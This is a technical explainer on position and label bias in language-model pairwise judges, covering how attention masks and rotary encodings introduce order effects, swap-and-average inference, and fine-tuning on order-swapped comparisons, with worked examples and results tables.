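# Order-invariant judge training and position-invariant inference for language-model judges

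## What an order-invariant judge is, and where order enters a language model

A pairwise judge is a language model that receives a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers use such judges in place of paid human raters for tasks such as ranking chatbot responses, scoring variants of a model, filtering generated candidates and triaging documents (*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, 2026). They can also use the judge's preferences as a reward to train another model, and faults in the judge then affect what that model learns.

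Many language-model judges change their verdict when the two answers they are comparing swap places, although neither answer has changed. An order-invariant judge picks the same answer regardless of which comes first. The usual remedy is to run the judge in both orders and combine the results, which doubles the number of calls. Researchers have also tried to achieve order invariance with fewer calls by training the judge on swapped comparisons, rewarding it for giving the same verdict in both orders, or altering the parts of the network through which order affects the verdict.

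### One pair, two verdicts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 called it the more detailed one and cited its advice on dress code and language. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 called that one more detailed and cited forms of address, eye contact and communication style. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so someone who saw only one order would have had no reason to doubt it.

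Let p(a,b) be the probability that the judge prefers a when a stands first and b second. Then p(b,a) is the probability that it prefers b when b stands first. An order-invariant judge satisfies, for every question and every pair of answers,

p(a,b) = 1 − p(b,a)

The right-hand side is the probability that the judge picks a when a is shown second, so the equation requires a to have the same chance of winning in either position. This assumes that the judge must pick a winner. If the judge can also declare a tie, the probabilities of a win for a, a win for b and a tie must each be the same in both orders.

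This is stricter than requiring a stable verdict. Suppose p(a,b) = 0.90 and p(b,a) = 0.45. The judge favours a in both orders, but a's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.55 when a moves to second place. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found many such shifts in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. For swapped answers and three other irrelevant changes, the median model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. They point out that these shifts matter when the probability is used as a training reward, because they change the reward.

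A judge can satisfy the equation and still judge badly, for example by always picking the longer answer. A judge that gives 0.5 to every pair also satisfies it, although verdicts sampled from that judge would disagree between orders half the time. A test therefore has to separate the effect of order from random variation between runs. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, did so with four small open judges and deterministic decoding. No verdict changed when they ran 100 pairs twice in the same order, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

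### Slots, candidates and labels

Most judges answer with a letter that refers to a slot in the prompt. If candidate a is first and the judge outputs "A", it has chosen a. After the swap, "B" is the same choice, and a second "A" would mean that the judge now prefers b. An order-invariant judge must therefore change its letter after a swap to keep choosing the same candidate. Anyone who compares verdicts across the two orders has to translate letters into candidates first. A developer who forgets this step and rewards identical letters will train a judge to pick the same slot every time.

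The letter also creates label bias, a tendency to favour a candidate because of the symbol attached to it, such as "A", rather than its position in the prompt (position bias). The two are hard to tell apart in a typical prompt because the first answer is always "Assistant A". Zheng and colleagues separated them by renaming the assistants. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and three judges compare the answers. Under the default names, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases and the second in none. Under the new names, it favoured the first in 11.2% and the second in 28.7%, and it gave the same verdict in both orders in 56.2% of cases, up from 23.8%. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore bias towards the name "Assistant A". Renaming had little effect on GPT-4, whose verdicts agreed across orders in 65.0% of cases before and 66.2% after.

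These rates come from pairs that even people sometimes could not tell apart, so they overstate position bias on easier pairs. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, ran 15 judges through more than 150,000 evaluations and found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on their length.

Fully separating position bias from label bias requires four prompts per pair, covering both orders under both labellings. The ordinary swap keeps each letter in its slot, so it measures the two biases together. If each letter moves with its candidate instead, the swap isolates position bias, but a judge that always prefers "A" will look perfectly stable.

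### Three measures on ten pairs

Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same candidate in both orders. Order-averaged accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when the judge sees every pair in both orders and each verdict counts separately. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. The ten invented pairs below show how much these three measures can differ.

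| Pair | Better candidate | Pick with a first | Pick with b first | Same candidate? | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | a | yes | 2 |
| 2 | b | b | b | yes | 2 |
| 3 | a | a | a | yes | 2 |
| 4 | b | b | b | yes | 2 |
| 5 | a | a | a | yes | 2 |
| 6 | a | b | b | yes | 0 |
| 7 | b | a | a | yes | 0 |
| 8 | a | a | b | no | 1 |
| 9 | b | a | b | no | 1 |
| 10 | a | a | b | no | 1 |

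Consistency is 7/10 (70%), order-averaged accuracy is 13/20 (65%), and consistent accuracy is 5/10 (50%). Pairs 6 and 7 raise consistency even though the judge is wrong about both.

When ties are impossible, any two of the measures fix the remaining one. On a flipping pair the judge picks each candidate once, so exactly one of its two verdicts is correct, as Shaik and colleagues note. Hence

order-averaged accuracy = consistent accuracy + ½ (1 − consistency)

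which gives 50% + 15% = 65% here. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% on order-averaged accuracy and zero on the other two. Consistent accuracy can never exceed consistency, and this cap can bind hard: Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge that Shaik and colleagues tested, flipped on 50.4% of pairs from the benchmark JudgeBench, so it cannot have judged more than 49.6% of them correctly in both orders.

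Accuracy measured in a single order can be misleading. The judge in the table picks the first answer on every flipping pair, so it would score 80% if the better answer always came first and 50% if it always came second. The data in CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, always show the better answer first, so Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order before using it.

Some audits report direction instead of consistency. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias as how far the first slot's win rate, over both orders, is from 0.5. In the table, the first slot wins 13 of 20 verdicts, a bias of 0.15. If pair 10 flipped the other way, the bias would fall to 0.05 while consistency stayed at 70%, because opposite flips cancel. A low score on this measure therefore does not show that a judge is order-invariant.

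### The two places where order enters

A language model processes text as tokens, which are about the size of a word or smaller, and represents each token as a vector of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately.

For the attention step, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three fixed matrices, called projections, to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The product of token i's query with token j's key measures how strongly i should draw on j. The layer turns these scores into weights that sum to one and adds up the values:

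hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here hᵢ is the new information for token i, and d is the number of entries in the query vector. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so if the layer did nothing more, shuffling the prompt would leave every token's result unchanged, and the model would treat the text as a bag of words. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies the two components that make order matter.

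The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the sum runs over j ≤ i. If a prompt contains the question, then a, then b, the model encodes a with only the question as context, but encodes b with both the question and a as context. After a swap, b has only the question as context, and a has both the question and b. The token that produces the verdict attends to both answers in either order, but the vectors that represent them differ between the two orders.

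Position encoding gives the model information about each token's position. The most popular scheme, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. If answer b has 200 tokens and the verdict directly follows the second answer, the last token of answer a is 201 places before the verdict when a comes first, but only one place before it when a comes second. The same words then get a different score, and so a different attention weight.

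Nothing else in the network adds an order effect. The projections, feed-forward layers and normalisation steps (which rescale vectors to a standard size) each process one token's vector at a time. They use the same weights at every position and receive no position number, so a given input vector produces the same output vector wherever the token stands. They do pass on any order effect that attention has already introduced, and later layers build on it. A change to the architecture must therefore address both the mask and the encoding in every layer. Wang and colleagues prove that a suitable change to both makes the output independent of the order of the answers. The change must also preserve the order of words within each answer, because shuffling them would change the answer.

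This analysis does not cover labels. The letter "A" is a token, and when the candidates swap places but the letters stay fixed, each letter is attached to different text. A model without any position effect could still show label bias.

It is harder to predict which end of the prompt gains. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which held the answer to a question, and compared normal inference with a version that blocked attention between documents. In general, causal attention favoured distant text, while RoPE favoured nearby text. The training data may add another bias.

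### Order effects in recent judges

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates a position coefficient, β, for each judge. In its model, the log-odds that the judge picks a over b are 2θ + 2β when a stands first and 2θ − 2β when a stands second, where θ is the judge's preference for a based on content. A positive β means the judge favours the first slot, and a negative β means it favours the second. Leaving ties aside, the requirement p(a,b) = 1 − p(b,a) is equivalent to β = 0. Estimating β requires both orders, because a single order yields only the sum θ + β, which could be high because the first answer is better or because the judge favours the first slot.

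They ran three judges at temperature 0 on pairs from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. The odds and percentages below are calculated from β.

| Judge | β | Odds in favour of the second slot multiplied by | Chance that the second slot wins an even pair, ties aside | Pairs where the first slot won both times | Pairs where the second slot won both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
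| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 1.2 | 55% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 3.1 | 76% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | 110 | 99% | 1 | 794 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's interval includes zero. Claude-Haiku-4.5 strongly favored the second slot. If the counts come from the main SummEval sample of 1,000 pairs, it chose the second summary in about four pairs out of five. The exact bias estimates are less reliable than the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge with a true β of 2.0, their method returned 1.40, so it may understate large biases. Their prompt also required the judge to answer with a single letter that stayed with the slot, so β includes any preference for the letter "B".

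The direction of the bias may differ on other material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model, GPT-4o-mini, leans toward the first answer instead, which won most of the verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. This count shows position bias only if the better answer came first about as often as it came second.

Other evidence, however, suggests that the strongest judges now have little position bias. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts change when the order is swapped than when the same prompt is repeated. The excess was at most 6 in 100 for five language-model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from 2024. But all eight typed decision models showed position bias, with an excess of up to 24, even though the prompt told every judge to ignore the order. Small models also do badly. The four judges tested by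 Shaik and colleagues flipped on 31.5 to 50.4% of JudgeBench pairs, and *Reliability without Validity*, which audited 21 judges, reports bias ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

Order effects thus remain largest in the cheap judges that developers are most likely to run in bulk. The lack of a written explanation may be part of the cause. The typed decision models and the SummEval judges wrote none, while the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' test did, but the design of that test cannot show whether this made the difference. Shaik and colleagues asked their small judges to reason briefly before the verdict, and those judges still changed their verdicts when the order changed.

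## Judging both orders and combining the verdicts

The simplest remedy for order effects leaves the judge unchanged and varies the order of the answers. It has three common forms, the first two of which Zheng and colleagues described in 2023. The first, tie on disagreement, runs the judge in both orders, declares a winner only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise records a tie. Zheng and colleagues used this approach and called it conservative. The second, more aggressive form puts the answers in a random order and runs the judge once, so that over many pairs the bias helps each side about equally often. The third, swap-and-average, also runs the judge in both orders, but instead of combining verdicts it averages an answer's probability of winning from first place with its probability of winning from second place.

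With a deterministic judge, both two-call forms are order-invariant because swapping the answers only exchanges the two runs. They differ in how much of the judge's preference they keep.

### A judge with a constant bias

The BayesJudge model, described earlier, treats order bias as a constant shift in the judge's log-odds. Let the numbers s and b be the judge's content preference for the better answer (2θ in that model) and its bias towards the first slot (2β). The better answer has log-odds of s + b when it is shown first and s − b when it is shown second.

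This model goes back to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 work on paired comparisons. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fit it to 21 language-model judges.

With s = 0.5 and b = 1.2, the better answer has log-odds of 1.7 in first place and −0.7 in second, which correspond to probabilities of 0.846 and 0.332. A judge that reports its more likely verdict therefore picks whichever answer comes first in both orders. The tie-on-disagreement rule abstains. Swap-and-average gives the better answer a mean probability of (0.846 + 0.332)/2 = 0.589 and picks it.

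Averaging works here for any size of bias. Let σ(x) be the probability that corresponds to log-odds x. The average exceeds one half when σ(s + b) + σ(s − b) > 1. Since σ(s − b) = 1 − σ(b − s), this is the same as σ(s + b) > σ(b − s), which holds exactly when s > 0. When the two verdicts conflict, averaging picks the more confident one. In the example, the judge gives the better answer an 85% probability of winning when it comes first, and gives the worse answer 67% when the order is reversed. Calling a tie on disagreement ignores that difference in confidence, so it produces a winner only when the content preference is larger than the bias.

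Averaging the probabilities understates the preference. Without bias, the judge would give the better answer a probability of 0.622, not 0.589, and with a bias of b = 3 the average would drop to 0.523. Cai and colleagues show that, for this reason, order-averaged probabilities generally do not fit a single scale of quality scores. Averaging the log-odds avoids the problem, since (s + b) and (s − b) average to s. The two methods always pick the same winner, so the choice between them matters only when a developer uses the strength of the preference, for example as a reward. Log-odds are unusable if the judge returns a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

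If b were the same for every pair, a developer could estimate it once, subtract it, and judge each new pair in one order. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) does this by replacing p with αp / (αp + 1 − p), where the constant α is chosen so that both slots win equally often. This adds ln α to the log-odds of every comparison. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) also shifts all score differences by one constant.

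Estimating b does not require a swapped pair. Suppose the judge compares x with y, y with z, and x with z, seeing the first-named answer first each time. Adding the first two log-odds and subtracting the third cancels the content preferences and leaves b. The general condition, given by Cai and colleagues, is that the comparisons must connect all the answers and contain at least one loop around which the order effects do not cancel.

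### What the second call buys

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 25.2% consistency and 22.2% consistent accuracy for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench. From these figures, the identity gives an accuracy of 22.2 + 37.4 = 59.6%, matching the reported accuracy.

Their JudgeBench figures do not satisfy the identity. For the same untrained model, the identity gives 38.7%, but the table reports 35.0%. Outputs that name neither candidate could explain a shortfall, because a pair can then count as inconsistent without containing a correct verdict. Such outputs cannot explain an excess, which is what the table shows for the Llama model they trained. Its reported accuracy is 57.1%, but its consistency and consistent accuracy allow at most about 53%, so the three numbers cannot all describe the same set of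 verdicts.

If a coin toss settles each tie, tie on disagreement is right on every pair that the judge gets right in both orders and, on average, on half of the pairs that flip. By the identity, this equals the order-averaged accuracy, which is also the expected accuracy of one judgment in a random order, so the second call does not improve expected accuracy. The table gives the calculation for the pair with s = 0.5 and b = 1.2, both for a judge that reports its more likely verdict and for one that samples a verdict from its probabilities.

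| Method | Calls | Likelier verdict | Sampled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie on disagreement | 2 | tie | 28% right, 10% wrong, 62% tie |
| Tie on disagreement, coin toss for ties | 2 | 50% right | 59% right |
| One judgment in random order | 1 | 50% right | 59% right |
| Swap-and-average | 2 | right | right (uses the probabilities directly) |

The second call does identify the pairs on which order decided the verdict. A developer can send those pairs to a person or a stronger judge, or drop them from a training set. A weak judge produces many such pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that the verdict failed to reverse on 25.3% of them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Declaring a tie on disagreement would leave all of those pairs without a winner.

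Such a tie can mean that the answers are equally good, or that the bias was larger than a real difference between them. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied the same ambiguity with a different remedy, prompts that tell the judge to ignore citations. As the prompts became stricter, the judges stopped rewarding citations on answers of equal content and kept at least 93.0% accuracy when one answer was plainly wrong. But the judges also began to call ties on pairs where human annotators had confirmed a moderate quality gap. A test with only equal pairs and obvious errors would have missed this loss. Under tie on disagreement, too, ties are informative only if the developer knows how often they fall on pairs with a clear human preference.

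### One judgment in random order

For the pair in the example, judging in a random order gives 0.846 or 0.332 with equal probability. The expected value is 0.589, the same as for swap-and-average, with half as many judge calls. But any single result will be about 0.26 above or below that. Random order therefore suits totals over many pairs, such as a model's win rate, much better than decisions about individual pairs, such as which answer to keep.

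For a total, it can even be the better use of a fixed budget. Suppose a developer can afford 2N calls to estimate a judge's accuracy A, and further labelled pairs are available. One option is to judge 2N pairs once each in random order. Each verdict scores 1 or 0, with variance A(1 − A), so the estimate has variance A(1 − A)/2N. The other option is to judge N pairs in both orders. Each pair then scores 1, ½ or 0, and if F is the share of pairs that flip, the estimate has variance

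[A(1 − A) − F/4] / N

Judging new pairs gives a more precise estimate than judging the same pairs again in the other order whenever F < 2A(1 − A). The right-hand side is how often verdicts on two unrelated pairs would differ in correctness. Judging a pair in both orders is worthwhile only if the two verdicts conflict more often than that.

In the MT-Bench figures from Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, the better choice depends on the model. The untrained Qwen3-32B has 78.5% accuracy and flips on 16.6% of pairs, well below its threshold of 34%, so judging new pairs would be better. Llama-3.1-8B flips on 74.8%, above its threshold of 48%, so judging each pair in both orders would be better. The same calculation applies to estimating a win rate, with A as that rate.

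Exact balance between orders also matters less when there are several judgments per item. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this on a related problem, the order in which a prompt lists a rubric's possible scores. With ten judgments per item, scores from balanced and random orders correlated about equally well with human scores. The difference in correlation ranged from −0.008 to +0.015, and its confidence interval included zero in 10 of 12 comparisons. Varying the order improved agreement with people only when the judge had a strong initial bias.

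*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used a judge that ranked five responses at a time, and randomised their order in every call so that position bias would not favour any one model. Over 15,000 rankings, the chance that a response came first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its place in the prompt, compared with 20% for a judge without position bias.

### Measured gains from averaging

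Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two ways of combining orders on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer. Their judges had to choose one of two answers, and a tie earned half a point. Under that scoring, tie on disagreement gets the average of the accuracies in the two orders, which is also the expected accuracy of a single judgment in a random order. Any further gain from swap-and-average comes from using the probabilities.

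| Judge | Reasoning before verdict | Tie on disagreement (%) | Swap-and-average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o | no | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 58.9 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | yes | 56.3 | 63.9 |
| Mistral-7B | no | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | yes | 59.6 | 69.7 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | no | 48.2 | 48.8 |

The small judges mostly gained 5 to 10 points, while GPT-4o gained less than one. This gap was wider when the prompt allowed ties. In that setting, Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning rose from 56.7% to 73.1% when the researchers averaged its two distributions before taking a verdict instead of after. GPT-4o rose from 88.1% to 88.4%.

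The pattern arises because the two methods treat a pair differently only if its verdict flips when the order is swapped. In a forced choice, the accuracy gain from averaging is F(r − ½), where F is the share of pairs that flip and r is the share of those that averaging resolves correctly. The gain is therefore at most F/2. A judge that flips on 6% of pairs can gain at most 3 points, so the most consistent recent judges have little to gain from swap-and-average.

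Averaging can also lower accuracy. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, it raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B with reasoning from 51.0% under tie on disagreement to 79.5%. On the harder chat pairs, it lowered the same judge's accuracy from 51.0% to 39.3%. The judge scored near chance on both sets under tie on disagreement, but averaging revealed a content preference that was usually right on the ordinary pairs and usually wrong on the harder ones. This preference is the s in the model, and removing the order bias does not correct it.

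Developers who need a confidence as well as a winner are better off keeping the averaged probability. In the test that allowed ties, Llama-3.1-8B had a mean squared error of 0.240 when the verdicts were combined afterwards. Averaging the probabilities first and then declaring the likelier winner was more accurate but raised the error to 0.265, because it turned near-even cases into firm verdicts. Keeping the average as a number lowered the error to 0.222.

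Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested scoring each answer in a separate prompt, which removes any effect of candidate order. This takes two calls, as swapping does. Without reasoning, and using the mean of the score distribution, Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% on RewardBench with separate scoring, about 5 points above its best result with swap-and-average. GPT-4o did better with pairs, reaching 90.5% against 88.0% with separate scoring. For a small judge, a more elaborate pairwise method should therefore also have to beat separate scoring.

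### Where the constant-bias model fails

A judge's b can change with the answers it compares. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always returned a tie for two identical answers but often favoured one slot when the answers were similar. As described earlier, GPT-4o-mini favours the second slot on news summaries and the first on another set of questions. A correction measured on one kind of material may therefore be wrong for another.

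Swap-and-average works even when the bias varies from pair to pair, provided that it is equally strong in both orders of the same pair. It fails when the bias depends on which answer comes first. Zhao and colleagues looked for such an effect with citations, and ran 1,600 comparisons of identical answers to separate it from general position bias. Suppose a judge has a first-slot bias of 1.2 only when the answer with citations comes first, and the plain answer is better, with s = 0.5. The plain answer has log-odds of 0.5 in first place and −0.7 in second, or probabilities of 0.622 and 0.332. The average is 0.477, so the worse answer wins. The combined verdict is order-invariant, but half of the difference between the two biases remains in it.

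Written reasoning causes a different problem, because the judge's probability for the final letter then depends on that reasoning, which usually leaves little doubt about the verdict. For GPT-4o on RewardBench pairs, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the average standard deviation of the verdict distribution fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it. If a response gets a probability near 1 in one order and near 0 in the other, the average is close to one half, and which side of one half it falls on depends on tiny differences.

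Reasoning barely changed the average gap between GPT-4o's judgments in the two orders, which was 0.086 with reasoning and 0.087 without. But the mean squared gap rose from 0.037 to 0.083. Gaps range from 0 to 1, so a mean and mean square this close imply that almost every gap with reasoning was either negligible or a complete reversal. Reasoning had replaced many moderate shifts with fewer complete reversals. If the judge samples its reasoning at random, some of these reversals would also occur between repeated runs in the same order. Separating them from order effects takes several runs per order, which multiplies the computation. Llama-3.1-8B, however, was more accurate with reasoning than without it.

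Some judges provide no probabilities. With one verdict per order, each verdict counts as 1 or 0, so averaging them is the same as declaring a tie when they disagree. A developer can instead estimate the probabilities by sampling many verdicts, or ask the judge to score each answer numerically and average each answer's scores over both orders.

### More than two candidates

Two answers can be ordered in 2 ways, three in 6, four in 24 and five in 120, so judging a list in every order soon becomes impractical. Cyclic shifts require fewer orders. For four answers, the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each answer in each place once. However, most neighbouring answers stay together. For example, A comes directly before B in three of the four orders. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues therefore add the reverse order, DCBA, when they train on questions with four options.

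Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, had a judge compare four answers in seven fixed orders to find the most factual one. The judge scored and ranked all four in each run, and a weighted average over the runs, based mainly on scores and ranks, decided the winner. On 300 questions from RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 84.17% to 89.33% for GPT-5.4 and from 78.00% to 85.00% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 improved on 30 questions and got worse on 14. The baseline was a single run in one order, so some of the gain may come from averaging seven runs rather than from changing the order.

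Huang and colleagues support the method with a bound on majority voting. If each run picks the best answer with probability q above one half, independently of the others, the majority of K runs is wrong with probability at most exp(−2K(q − ½)²). For K = 7 and q = 0.84, the bound is about 0.20, which is higher than the 0.16 error rate of a single run, so it does not guarantee that voting helps. Independence is also doubtful when the same judge reads the same answers each time. Huang and colleagues present the result only as intuition.

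The gains on pairs were smaller. On 100 JudgeBench pairs per model, a version that judged both orders added 2.70 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It overrode the original verdict only if a separate judge, after working out its own answer to the question, confirmed the new winner, so the gains do not measure the effect of swapping the order alone.

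## Supervised fine-tuning on order-swapped comparisons

Judging each pair in both orders doesn't make the judge itself less biased. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs, can instead train the judge on comparisons in both orders, after which it judges each new pair once. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) introduced this procedure under the name swap augmentation.

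### How to swap a training example

Each JudgeLM training example contains a question, two answers, a score for each answer and a written explanation. GPT-4, the teacher model, supplied the scores and explanations. In one example, the question is how many albums a band that made two would have made if it had released two more. Answer 1 is "4", and answer 2 is an unfinished sentence. The scores are 10 and 1, and the explanation is that Assistant 2's response is incomplete.

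To make the swapped copy, a developer takes three steps:

1. Exchange the two answers and leave the slot labels where they are.
2. Exchange the scores, or change the correct verdict from "A" to "B" or the reverse. A tie stays a tie.
3. Rewrite the explanation so that every reference still points to the same answer.

In the album example, the scores become 1 and 10, and the explanation now calls Assistant 1's response incomplete.

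The explanation is the easiest part to get wrong when swapping the order. A script has to exchange both names at once, because changing every "Assistant 1" to "Assistant 2" and then every "Assistant 2" to "Assistant 1" leaves only "Assistant 1" in the text. Phrases such as "the first answer" and "the former" also need changing. A judge that reasons before scoring would learn from these mistakes to give verdicts that contradict its reasoning. They matter less in JudgeLM, which outputs its scores before the explanation.

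Developers who know the correct verdicts can avoid the rewriting. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of sampling judgments from a teacher model and sorting them by whether the verdict is correct. Supervised fine-tuning uses the correct judgments, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the judge to prefer a correct judgment to an incorrect one. A developer can also run the teacher on the swapped prompt to get an explanation written for that order. However, if the teacher makes more mistakes when the better answer comes second, the filter discards more of those examples, and the better answer comes first more often in the remaining data.

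Swapping also limits how much order bias the student learns from its teacher. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 85.8% of JudgeLM's validation pairs, and its verdict changed on the rest. A student that sees each pair only in the teacher's order can learn this bias. The swapped copy keeps the verdict but moves the preferred answer to the other slot, so neither slot wins more often in the training data. If the verdict is wrong, both copies contain the error.

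### Both copies or a balanced set

Including both orders of each pair doubles the training set. Label balancing avoids this by keeping one copy of each pair and arranging the orders so that the preferred response appears in each slot half the time. According to *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), developers with larger datasets have used balancing to save training time.

Both methods discourage a judge from favouring one slot throughout. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the correct verdict. In the constant-bias model, with content preference s and first-slot bias b, this loss over the two orders is

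L = −ln σ(s + b) − ln σ(s − b)

For any fixed s, the loss is smallest at b = 0. With s = 0.5, a bias of 1.2 raises the loss from 0.95 to 1.27. In a balanced dataset, half the pairs contribute the first term and half the second, so a bias that is the same for every pair raises the average loss in the same way.

Balancing a dataset as a whole can fail when the bias varies with the material. If the better answer usually comes first in maths questions and second in chat questions, a judge can learn a different position preference for each subject, even when the totals are equal. Randomising the order of each pair prevents this on average, but small groups can still be unbalanced by chance. Among 50 pairs, the share with the better answer first typically differs from one half by about 7 percentage points. Including each pair in both orders gives an exact balance for every subject, length and style.

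Training on the copies takes time that could have gone to new pairs. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods under reinforcement learning and found that the one with higher consistency at equal training time varied by benchmark.

### What swapping added in JudgeLM

Zhu and colleagues tested swap augmentation on a 7-billion-parameter judge with 3,500 training examples. They checked and corrected GPT-4's verdicts on 5,000 validation pairs, then measured how often the judge agreed with them. They also recorded how often a swap changed the verdict in favour of each slot, counting changes to or from a tie. The table compares the result with those of judges they trained without swapping.

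| Judge size | Training examples | Swapped copies | Agreement with GPT-4 (%) | Consistency (%) | Changes favouring first slot (%) | Changes favouring second slot (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3,500 | no | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11 |
| 7B | 3,500 | yes | 76.51 | 78.89 | 15.34 | 5.77 | 9.57 |
| 7B | 10,000 | no | 78.89 | 78.25 | 17.30 | 4.45 | 12.85 |
| 7B | 100,000 | no | 83.71 | 82.62 | 12.31 | 5.07 | 7.24 |
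| 13B | 3,500 | no | 80.61 | 78.91 | 14.68 | 6.41 | 8.27 |
| 33B | 3,500 | no | 85.38 | 85.16 | 9.34 | 5.50 | 3.84 |

Swapping raised consistency by 5.4 points and removed about a fifth of the changed verdicts. Most of the improvement came from pairs on which the judge had favoured the first slot. Agreement rose by only 0.64 points, or 32 pairs, which is about the sampling error of a single agreement figure. Some of the gain in consistency may come from longer training, because adding a copy of every example doubles the number of examples in each pass.

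Adding training data improved the judge more than swapping did. The judge trained on 100,000 examples without swapping was more consistent than the swapped judge, and its agreement with GPT-4 was about 7 points higher. An unswapped judge trained on 10,000 examples was nearly as consistent as the swapped judge, with 2.4 points more agreement. Zhu and colleagues spent about $4,000 on 100,000 examples, so the additional 6,500 examples would have cost about $260 at that rate. The 13B judge, trained without swapping, was as consistent as the swapped 7B judge. Swapped copies are attractive mainly because they need no new labels.

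The constant-bias model suggests why more training data and larger models help. A judge that can tell more clearly which answer is better flips on fewer pairs, even if its bias stays the same.

When the 7B judge wrote its explanation before the scores, the gap between how often it favoured the first slot and the second fell from 13.11 to 4.50 points, a much larger drop than swapping produced. But consistency rose only from 73.45% to 74.39%, because the judge favoured the first slot less often but the second more often.

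Giving the judge a reference answer during training and use had a larger effect on consistency than swapping. It raised consistency to 81.23% and agreement to 80.15%. This method requires a good reference answer for every question, which open-ended tasks often lack.

Using 100,000 examples, Zhu and colleagues combined swapping with training with reference answers, some of which they randomly left out. In tests without references, the combination raised consistency over plain training by 1.0 point for the 7B judge, 2.0 for the 13B and 3.4 for the 33B, but lowered agreement by 2.6, 1.5 and 1.0 points respectively. The changes to the references may have caused the loss of agreement, so it is unclear whether swapping itself reduces accuracy. The resulting 33B judge was consistent on 91.4% of pairs, more than its GPT-4 teacher.

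### Higher accuracy with little change in consistency

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) got a different result with a larger training set. In *OffsetBias*, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 268,000 examples of existing preference data and 8,504 new pairs. In the new pairs, the worse answer contains a serious error but has a style that judges tend to favor. They included swapped copies of all the pairwise data, then trained another judge without the copies.

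They tested both judges on three benchmarks. LLMBar checks whether a judge prefers the answer that follows the instruction, and includes pairs designed to mislead it. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench consists of chatbot answers. Each cell below gives the result without swapped copies, then with them. Consistent accuracy follows from the identity given earlier and assumes that the judge always picks one of the two answers.

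| Benchmark | Order-averaged accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Consistent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 76.4 → 81.4 | 88.5 → 91.9 | 70.7 → 77.4 |
| HHH-Alignment | 88.5 → 88.7 | 93.2 → 90.0 | 85.1 → 83.7 |
| MT-Bench | 78.7 → 80.5 | 88.3 → 88.4 | 72.9 → 74.7 |

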